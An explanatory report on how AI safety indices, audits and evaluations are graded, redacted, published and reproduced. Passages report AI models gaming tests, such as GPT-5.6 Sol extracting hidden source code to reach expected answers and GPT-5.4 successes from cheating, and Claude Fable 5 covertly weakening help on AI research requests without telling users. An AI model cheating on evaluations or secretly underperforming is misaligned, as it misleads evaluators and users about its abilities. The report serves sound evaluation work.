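The experts disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. When judging how DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai handle whistleblowers, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Chinese companies have another reason to object to their grades, since they may pay more attention to government standards and draft laws than to the voluntary policies that American companies publish. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to help them account for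 this.

xAI shows how hard it is to separate silence from conduct. It failed to return the survey in 2026 and its score nearly halved, but the experts also criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. The published grades don't show how much each of these contributed.

A zero may mean that the graders missed something. For six companies that sent no report, the Transparency Index team searched public sources both by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found information the manual search had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it missed information the manual search had found on an average of eight. The team combined the two searches and then let every company correct the result.

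Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a company that doesn't document them deserves a low score. That rule is fair for an index meant to hold companies to account. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know how dangerous a company is, because a careful but secretive company gets the same score as a careless one. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

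### Writing to the rubric

The indices' makers publish their criteria in detail, so a company can write its documents to fit them. SaferAI suggests improvements for every company on every criterion, and its study checks whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could score well by setting a danger threshold so high that no model would ever cross it, or by promising an audit and then choosing a weak auditor. The Transparency Index also gives credit to a company that admits it lacks a piece of information and names the supplier that has it.

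Scores on the Transparency Index rose by almost ten points on average after the companies saw their first results and responded. Part of the increase came from correcting mistakes and part from new disclosure, which the index is meant to encourage. But Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into them. A company with staff available for this work may therefore score higher than an equally open company without them.

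Tailoring disclosures to an index's rubric does less harm when a criterion requires a company to act as well as write. A company has to measure its water use before reporting it, and appoint a risk officer before naming one, but it can promise to "consider" pausing without doing anything further. Index makers have tightened some of their rules accordingly. In 2024, a developer could earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

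### What a customer can infer

A bank can use these indices to learn what kind of supplier it would depend on. Customers can hold a company to its commitments if it has a detailed framework and a whistleblowing policy. A poor grade for governance is a reason to ask who can stop a release, and to require notice of incidents in the contract. A supplier that has never published who can stop a release may be willing to tell the bank privately.

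Individual indicators are often more useful than the total score. On the Transparency Index, Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, plus some that OpenAI didn't. But one of the two it missed was for disclosing a policy on keeping and deleting data, which a bank would care about more than most of the other 99 indicators. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI were among the companies that disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring model versions. A bank that buys from any of them should ask how much warning it will get before the model behind its chatbot changes. These findings are a year old, so the bank should first check that they still hold.

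The grades are much less useful for choosing a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that they don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. Only four of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators are about benchmarks, and the results come from the companies' flagship models. If better results raised a company's Current Harms grade from a C to a B, its overall score would rise by only a sixth of a point, because that domain is one of six. Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on Current Harms, partly because of its benchmark results, but has a lower overall grade. And because each company gets a single grade, a bank can't use it to tell whether a developer's cheapest model or its best one is better at explaining an overdraft.

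## How are audit results published, and who decides what is left out?

The people who edit a developer's public documents influence its grades in the company indices. Audits have a similar problem, because the developer usually has some say over what gets published. An auditor may learn a great deal inside a company, but customers and lawmakers learn only what is made public.

### Five routes to the public

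Readers generally learn most when the auditor writes its own report, as METR (2026) did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was trying to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. A company summarizing the results itself could have quoted only the highest figure to look advanced, or only the lowest to look safe.

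Developers also describe outside tests in system cards, the reports they publish at a model's release about its tests, risks and safeguards. In the executive summary of the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives METR's testing one sentence, saying the findings were consistent with its own assessment of how far the models speed up AI research. Anthropic doesn't say there which tests METR ran or how confident METR was. METR's list of its model reports includes neither model, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's account.

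Government institutes sometimes publish summaries of their tests. In late 2024, the American and British institutes released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Institutes that draw on classified knowledge have to leave out much of the detail, and they don't publish a report on every model they test.

The public learns even less from a certificate. Anthropic lists its ISO 42001 certificate among its voluntary commitments, as independent validation of how it manages risk. A customer learns that the company met the standard's requirements, but not what weaknesses the certifier noticed.

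Some audit results go only to the developer or a government. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. A private report can be franker, and the developer can fix a fault before attackers hear of it. But outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed it. They may not even know that an audit took place, as would be the case if a company silently withdrew from METR's exercise in early 2026.

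### Two documents about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card. In March, METR published a review of a separate document, Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage human work. The system card and the review differ in scope, and a customer who read only one of them would have missed a lot.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is much broader. It gives scores on standard tests of ability, such as operating a computer, and Anthropic's own assessment of the model's alignment. Its dated changelog records several corrections within two weeks. Most are trivial, but one changes a commitment about "all future models" above a certain ability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic says the new wording matches the original commitment in an earlier card. The new wording is still a narrower promise, and few readers would have noticed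 the change without the changelog.

METR's review (2026) is narrower but more critical. METR read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public risk report, saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it found weak reasoning in several places and some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more to find. This criticism appeared on 12 March, a month after the risk report, when customers were already using the model.

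Anthropic can also revise a document after an auditor has criticised it. METR (2026) handled this well in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report. Anthropic planned to change the section, so METR published one review of the original text and another that took the expected changes into account, and recommended the first to readers. If METR had published only the second, readers might have thought that Anthropic's original argument was as good as the revised one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

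### The fight over publication control

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR works with both companies, so the companies don't seem to have applied such a ban to whole organisations.

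According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it makes large cuts.

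Anonymous sources in a negotiation may have their own reasons to talk, but these replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic's right to sign off newcomers' reports is a form of editorial control, and METR's reports on OpenAI's models show that such control existed before the talks. The June report on GPT-5.6 Sol carries a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR had published the same notice with its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR says that both sides understood the June review as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An informal understanding like this is most likely to fail when the public most needs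 it, after an evaluator finds something very damaging.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look "under the hood"* (Syzov, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. It can require METR to redact information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Newer evaluators may still need Anthropic's approval.

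### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models came out three weeks later under much broader redaction terms, perhaps because the work had begun in August. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so most of the key evidence was left out. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

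The conclusions lost some of their qualifications as they spread. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate of a doubled pace applied to well-specified tasks and was the view of most METR staff on the project. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly". Readers who wanted to check the claim couldn't see most of the evidence.

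The risk report Anthropic published in August shows how a finding can change between a private version and a public one. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but one that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.4. Publishing "roughly two" instead seems unlikely to have revealed a trade secret.

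### The case for redaction and the case against

Public reports should leave out details that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, such as the exact prompts and answers when testers get a model to help with a biological weapon. Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker but still good reason to withhold details. Developers will show evaluators less if what they show may reach their rivals, and METR itself thinks it valuable that developers can share technical details in confidence. Publishing a faster way to train models could also speed up the AI race that many evaluators worry about. Evaluators can also be hacked, as METR's two near-misses in 2026 showed.

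The same information can be useful both to a competitor and to someone judging risk. For example, an outside expert checking whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research would want to know how Anthropic trains its models, and so would a competitor. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have read it differently from METR. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and readers need a good deal of trust in METR's judgement to accept its November verdict.

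There are strong reasons to redact instructions that would help an attacker, and reasonable grounds for redacting many commercial secrets. The case for letting the developer alone decide what counts as a secret is much weaker, because the developer also has an interest in looking safe.

### Which remedies would work

Marked redactions take little effort and show readers where something is missing and roughly how much. But they can't show that a company left a fact out of the document from the start. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic disclosed in August, presuming that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

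A statement from the auditor, which knows what it saw, is more useful than a redaction alone because it can tell readers whether the missing material matters. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had left out of its GPT-5 report, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. An auditor that hopes to be invited back may soften its statement, but a contractual right to call a redaction unjustified makes it easier to be candid.

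A fixed review period would stop a company from delaying an unwelcome report until it no longer matters. Security researchers have long used similar deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Ninety days would be too long for most AI audits. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July on 5 November, and another three months would have delayed it until February. Two or three weeks should be enough for a company to check a report for secrets. But the deadline would achieve little if the company could redact whatever it liked before then.

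Unlike the other remedies, giving a regulator the full report in confidence would let the public's representatives see more than everyone else does. Bank supervision in the United States already works this way, with examination reports that stay secret but that supervisors can act on. With a similar system for AI audits, someone with no shares in Anthropic could have checked METR's reading of the redacted evidence in November. The regulator would need secure computers, staff who understand the evidence, and the public's trust. A confidential report would also be a poor substitute for a public one, because customers can't base decisions on a document they never see.

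The regulator's copy and the auditor's public statement would work best together. The regulator could notice if the auditor played down what was missing, and if the regulator did nothing, the public would at least know there was something to ask about.

### STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests

Evaluators can also leave out important information without anyone asking them to. STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist meant to prevent this. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and has 28 items in six groups.

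| Group | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The ability and threat that the test concerns; which results would confirm or rule out a worrying ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9 items) | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the makers wrote and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
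| Elicitation (3 items) | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; how testers drew out the model's abilities |
| Performance (3 items) | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5 items) | If people took the test too: who they were, how they scored, and how testers got their best effort. If not: why not, and another point of comparison |
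| Interpretation (5 items) | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would prove it wrong; predictions about the near future; time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

A company can withhold sensitive details and still satisfy an item if it gives secrecy as the reason and a third party attests to what it left out. This is a sensible compromise, provided the third party is independent.

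In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three authors settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 items counted. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete, and for their best-reported tests OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable items, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

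None of the reports met the other seven items. They gave no sample questions and no full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and they didn't specify a concrete result that would have proved the conclusion wrong. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and published none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recalling facts.

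Other omissions could have misled readers about the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of a virology test, in which each question has one right answer. This suggested no progress, but on the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

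These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the average was probably worse. They also predate the STREAM checklist, so the companies weren't ignoring it. McCaslin helped write STREAM and naturally thinks its items matter, but the virology example alone is a good argument for them. A company could still satisfy every item with a badly chosen test, and STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps real people.

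### A leaflet for people who won't read the report

Few customers will read a technical report, however good it is. Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), a working draft from a company that audits AI systems, proposes a standard summary modelled on food labels and medicine leaflets. The summary grades fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance separately from A to E. It contains only text and figures from marked fields in the full audit report, so nobody can make the findings sound better while summarising them.

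Auditors score each check from 0 (no problem) to 5 (severe). The leaflet's grade depends on the worst score and on how many checks raise concerns. If three privacy checks score 1 and the fourth scores 5, the average is only 2, but the grade is D because a single 5 rules out anything better. In RiskRubric's weighted average, by contrast, good scores can hide a serious failure.

When a test's results vary between runs, the auditor records the worst run. This prevents one lucky run from hiding a fault, but it also means that a model tends to get a worse result the more times it is tested. If a fault shows up in 10% of runs, an auditor who does three runs has a 27% chance of seeing it, while one who does 20 has an 88% chance. The draft requires auditors to record the number of runs in the full report, and that number would be worth printing on the leaflet too.

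For language models, the leaflet must state how many prompts the auditor used, whether the benchmarks had become too easy to be informative, and what kind of use the model is meant for. The bank's chatbot would count as "high-stakes", along with medical and hiring tools, and would have to meet stricter thresholds, which Eticas has not yet published.

The draft's worked example shows why a grade needs a note on what the auditor didn't test. An audit of Career Scoops, a careers chatbot for schoolchildren, found that its tone was equally positive towards different groups. The auditors did not check whether the chatbot suggested the same careers to girls and boys with the same interests, which most parents would probably care about more than tone.

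### What a usable public report must state

A report can be much shorter than the evidence behind it and still be useful, but a reader needs to find the following in it:

- the exact model version, the software and safeguards around it, and the dates of the tests;
- the claim or threshold that the auditor checked, and who set it;
- who chose and paid the auditor, and its other ties to the developer;
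- what the auditor could see, and what it asked for but didn't get;
- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities;
- the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty, and how the result changes if cheating or other doubtful runs count differently;
- a comparison that gives the score meaning, such as human experts on the same version of the test;
- any sign that the model knew it was in a test;
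- what the developer had the right to change or block, what it removed and why, and whether the conclusions depend on the missing parts;
- any disagreement among the auditors or with the developer, and what changed after they raised it;
- which important questions the auditor did not test;
- the verdict with its limits in the same sentence, what evidence would overturn it, and when it expires.

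## Can a result be repeated when the model or the method changes?

If a report states the model version, the settings and the number of runs, other people can try to repeat the test. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples reads that a model gave in to 5% of attacks. Before relying on that figure, it should ask whether the same testers would get 5% if they reran the test tomorrow, whether another team would get 5% by following the published description, and whether the figure still holds for the model the developer offers today. These questions can have different answers. The same testers may get 5% every time using software that no other team has, and two teams may agree about a model that the developer has since replaced.

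*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that someone who fails to reproduce a finding often can't tell whether the finding was wrong, the methods differed, or the model changed while keeping its name.

### Why a name doesn't fix a model

Developers usually offer a model under both an alias and a dated name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" leads to whichever version the developer currently prefers, while a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should always lead to the same snapshot, so careful researchers avoid aliases. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people rate models over time, treated only dated snapshots and models with fixed, downloadable weights as frozen, and excluded 23 changeable names from its comparisons of frozen models.

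In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so people who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeated a test on OpenAI's models over 18 months and found that one model's error shifted sharply within a day, after OpenAI changed the model it provided under that name.

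A dated model name is better, but it keeps only part of the system constant. The developer can still change the filters, the serving software or the hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt from the same account to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026. Each answer carried a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. They collected 69,600 fingerprints. Even the steadiest dated snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints, and no name returned its most common one more than 19% of the time.

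OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, so many of the changes may reflect server maintenance that didn't affect the answers. But outsiders can't tell which changes did, and they may soon lose the code too, because OpenAI has marked it as deprecated.

A model's answers can vary even when the developer changes nothing. Models normally choose their words partly at random, and testers can remove most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero. Some variation remains because servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which occasionally changes the word the model chooses.

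Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested repeatability in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* by asking a model to rank ten candidate solutions and sending the same request again the next day. The rankings agreed at 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required in advance. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 between requests on the same day and 0.800 between requests on different days, so most of the disagreement didn't come from overnight updates. Switching between four providers didn't help. They acknowledge that their task was close to a worst case, because the candidates were nearly tied and a single swap changed the ranking. A pass-or-fail test should be steadier, but testers still need to run it several times and report how much the results vary.

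A model can also behave differently in two products on the same day. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) ran one scenario 30 times per condition, both through the programming interface that businesses use and in the consumer apps. Judging from its published intervals, one protective response from Claude appeared in 26 of 30 runs through the interface but 5 of 30 in the app, while another appeared in none through the interface and 22 in the app. One scenario is weak evidence of how the models behave in general, but it is still a good reason for the bank, which would build its chatbot through the interface, not to rely on tests of the app.

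### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because its new model, Claude Fable 5, limited its performance on some AI research tasks without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the main facts weren't in dispute. Anthropic had disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would give less effective help when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Requests about cybersecurity and biology went to a weaker model instead, with a visible notice.

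The claim that Anthropic didn't tell evaluators is therefore half right. An evaluator who read the system card would have known that the limit existed, but not which answers it had affected. Goldman's account contains no evidence that Anthropic was targeting evaluators. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of the model's AI research ability might consist almost entirely of requests that the limit affects. A low score would then have reflected the limit instead of the model's ability.

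Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy about a day after the release. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the company said that when users asked for help training frontier models, it would openly pass their requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Visible limits are much better, but evaluators still have to decide how to score them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several did this. Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of scores. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable got 93% and ranked 2nd when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had blocked, but got 56% and ranked 94th when every refusal counted as a failure.

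Both scores are correct. The first is roughly what a customer gets with the fallback to Opus switched on, and the second is roughly what a customer gets without it. Neither measures how much science Fable knows. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, which would make both scores out of date even if the model stayed the same. Evaluators should therefore report the number of refusals and fallbacks separately, so that readers can work out which score applies to them.

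### The harness and the budget

A team that tests the right snapshot may still get a different result because it uses a different harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in the company's own hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available, so a team without this feature would have underestimated the model. The token limit also affects results. When UK AISI raised it from 10 million to 100 million in one hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

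OpenAI recommends choosing the harness according to the claim being tested. To measure the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup that a capable user might reasonably have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both, even if this understates what one of them could do. To test safeguards, they should attack them with the resources a realistic attacker would have. Testers should report the claim, the harness and the budget, and describe the result as a lower bound if scores were still rising at the highest budget.

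This is sensible advice, though OpenAI also suggests its own open-source coding agent, Codex CLI, as a harness for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's models may well be better adapted to Codex than their competitors are. A comparison would be more convincing if it also used a second harness and reported both sets of results.

Repeating a test can also repeat a mistake. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. A rerun with the same scoring might have produced 13 hours again. For this reason, OpenAI wants evaluators to check samples of the model's work in every assessment and report how many apparent successes they excluded.

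### When the judge changes

When an AI model judges the answers, the result can depend heavily on which model is the judge. *MUSE* (2026) gave the same 190 exchanges to two judges. GPT-4o counted 12.1% of them as the tested model complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about compliance, GPT-4o counted the exchange and GPT-5.2 did not, so GPT-5.2 applied a stricter standard. Rewording the instructions to a single judge can also change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), 12 differently worded instructions to the same judge moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

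A judge can distort a ranking of models if it is stricter with some than with others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a study of jailbreaks in which the ranking reversed when the judge changed. With a judge that followed fixed rules, the attack's success rate was 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on Claude Haiku. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 36% on Sonnet and 64% on Haiku.

AI judges do especially badly when someone is attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested AI judges on 6,442 human-checked samples and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than a coin flip. Some popular attacks seemed to succeed largely because the judge wrongly counted harmless answers as harmful. One of these attacks tries many variations of the same prompt, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

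Judging whether an answer matches a known correct one is much easier. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three of its tests in August, most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, a measure of ability, changed by less than a point. The largest change was 2.7 points, and some of that may have come from an update to another test on the same day.

Human judges also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues that people have become harder to please. If so, an unchanged model could get worse ratings every year.

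The best protection is to save the models' answers. Even after a developer retires a model, testers can then have the old and new judges grade the same answers and compare both sets of grades with human grades.

### Is the difference bigger than chance?

Suppose testers try 200 attacks on each of two models. Ten (5%) succeed against model A and 16 (8%) succeed against model B. A different set of 200 attacks of the same kind would probably have given slightly different numbers, so this result alone doesn't establish that A is safer.

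A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could matter. It comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, the Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| | Successful attacks | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
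| Model A | 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Model B | 16 of 200 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% |

The intervals overlap between 5.0% and 9.0%. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when there is fairly good evidence of a difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The difference is 3 percentage points, with an interval that runs from B being about 2 points safer to A being about 8 points safer. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would appear in roughly one comparison out of five. The data therefore show neither that the models differ in safety nor that they are equally safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 8%, the testers would need about 1,060 attacks per model.

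Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which can mislead badly in safety tests. If no attack succeeds, its width is zero, wrongly implying certainty that no attack ever would. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found Wilson intervals to be among the best methods for pass-or-fail data. With no successes in 30 attempts, the Wilson interval extends from 0 to 11.4%.

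Even a good interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 200 attacks are 20 variations on each of ten tricks, they provide less information than the formula assumes. The interval also leaves out the judge's errors. In the *MUSE* example, changing the judge moved the rate by more than 7 points, more than the whole width of model A's interval.

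### Open tests and secret tests

Another team can repeat a test exactly only if it has the questions. But once the questions are public, models may learn them in training, even if developers try to prevent it. MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, an independent project that scored 26 AI benchmarks on several qualities, including how long they are likely to stay useful. The median longevity score was 5 out of 100. MLCommons' own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, which MLCommons attributes partly to its hidden prompts and the reserve prompts that can replace them.

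Secrecy also has drawbacks. It hides bad questions, and outsiders have to trust that the index maker ran the test properly. The questions may not stay secret, because testers normally have to send them to the developer's servers. When Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want to expose its private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

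Some index makers compromise by publishing part of the test. MLCommons released 1,200 of AILuminate's practice prompts as a demonstration, so outsiders can at least see what kind of questions the test contains. It also lets developers use the AILuminate name only for results from the official test, which should stop them from advertising a practice score as a grade. Others publish the questions but keep the answers secret, as with the physics test CritPt. This lets other people criticise the questions while making it harder for a model to memorise the solutions.

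MLCommons also plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between models, and to record who wrote each prompt and why it was included. It could publish the prompts it retires, since making them public would do little harm. Outsiders could then check at least the older part of the test.

Mostly secret questions seem better for a ranking that developers badly want to top. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% of its Intelligence Index, and it raised the weight to 45% later that month. If an audit will decide whether a company can release a model, though, a second independent team should have confidential access to the questions and rerun at least a sample. Otherwise, nobody outside the first team can tell whether it made a mistake.

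### Keeping an index comparable over time

Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the Intelligence Index in early August 2026 and 51 in September, after Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, partly with harder ones. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score also fell in January, from 73 to 50, when the index moved to version 4.0. Comparing scores across either change would wrongly suggest that AI models had got worse.

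An index should number every version of its method and print that number next to every score. A dated change log should explain what changed and why. After a change, the makers should rescore the older models that are still available. They should also run the old and new methods side by side for a while, so that readers can see how much of a change in score came from the method. The old scores should stay online, with a warning not to compare them directly with new ones.

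Repeating a result is harder when an index grades models relative to others. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the reference models for AILuminate as the best current small open models. If MLCommons updates the reference as those models improve, a system could fall from "Good" to "Fair" without any change in its answers. The grade should therefore appear with the date of the reference.

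METR handled a change particularly well in January 2026, when it revised its method for estimating time horizons. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The others were no longer available, would have needed major software changes, or were too weak to affect the trend. The new estimates ranged from 57% lower, for one version of GPT-4, to 55% higher, for GPT-5.

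METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses, which let readers separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new harness. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes with the old tasks and harness, 270 minutes with the old tasks and the new harness, and 320 minutes with the new tasks and harness. All three estimates had very wide ranges, so the differences may be partly noise. The revision nevertheless shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR keeps both sets of results online in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with the raw data and the code.

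Artificial Analysis changes its method much more often. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists seven numbered versions between August and November 2026. Earlier in the year, the company had held back changes to keep the index stable while developers released major models, but it decided that AI was advancing too fast to wait. Early in September, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Artificial Analysis replaced two tests, and the models tied at 53. A customer who had chosen Fable for its lead would have seen that lead disappear, even if neither model had changed.

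The company moves its published scores to each new version of its index, so readers can compare today's models fairly but may have to search old announcements for earlier scores. It also freezes each model's rating on one test, AA-Briefcase, when the model joins the index, which keeps the total stable. Raschka, whose model gallery uses these scores, notes that the rating on the test's own page can later change, so the published parts may no longer add up to the official total.

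Snyk, a company that sells security software, replaced its severity labels for AI models with a score from 0 to 1,000 in August 2026. The score multiplies how often attacks succeed by how much damage they would do. Snyk's *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) explains the reasons for the change clearly, and the new score should be more informative than a label such as "information disclosure". But the announcement doesn't give the method a version number or show any model rated under both systems. A customer whose rules blocked models with a certain label would have to work out a new threshold on their own.

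| | METR, January 2026 | Artificial Analysis, August to November 2026 | Snyk, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered method | Yes | Yes | None in the announcement |
| Change log | Detailed | Detailed | Explanation of the change |
| Older models | 14 of 33 re-estimated | Published scores moved to the new version | No rescoring described |
| Old and new compared | Model by model, with the harness tested separately | Typical and largest changes given in August | No |
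| Old results | Online with the data | In dated announcements | No archive described |

METR's approach is better for people following progress over years, while Artificial Analysis's is better for buyers comparing the models on sale this month. Artificial Analysis could serve both groups by publishing a complete archive of old scores alongside its version history.

### Corrections and appeals

Index makers also need a way to fix mistakes. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Artificial Analysis has fixed errors in its answer keys and stopped marking code as wrong merely because it ran slowly. Both kept their corrections visible, which is better than quietly replacing a number that customers may already have used.

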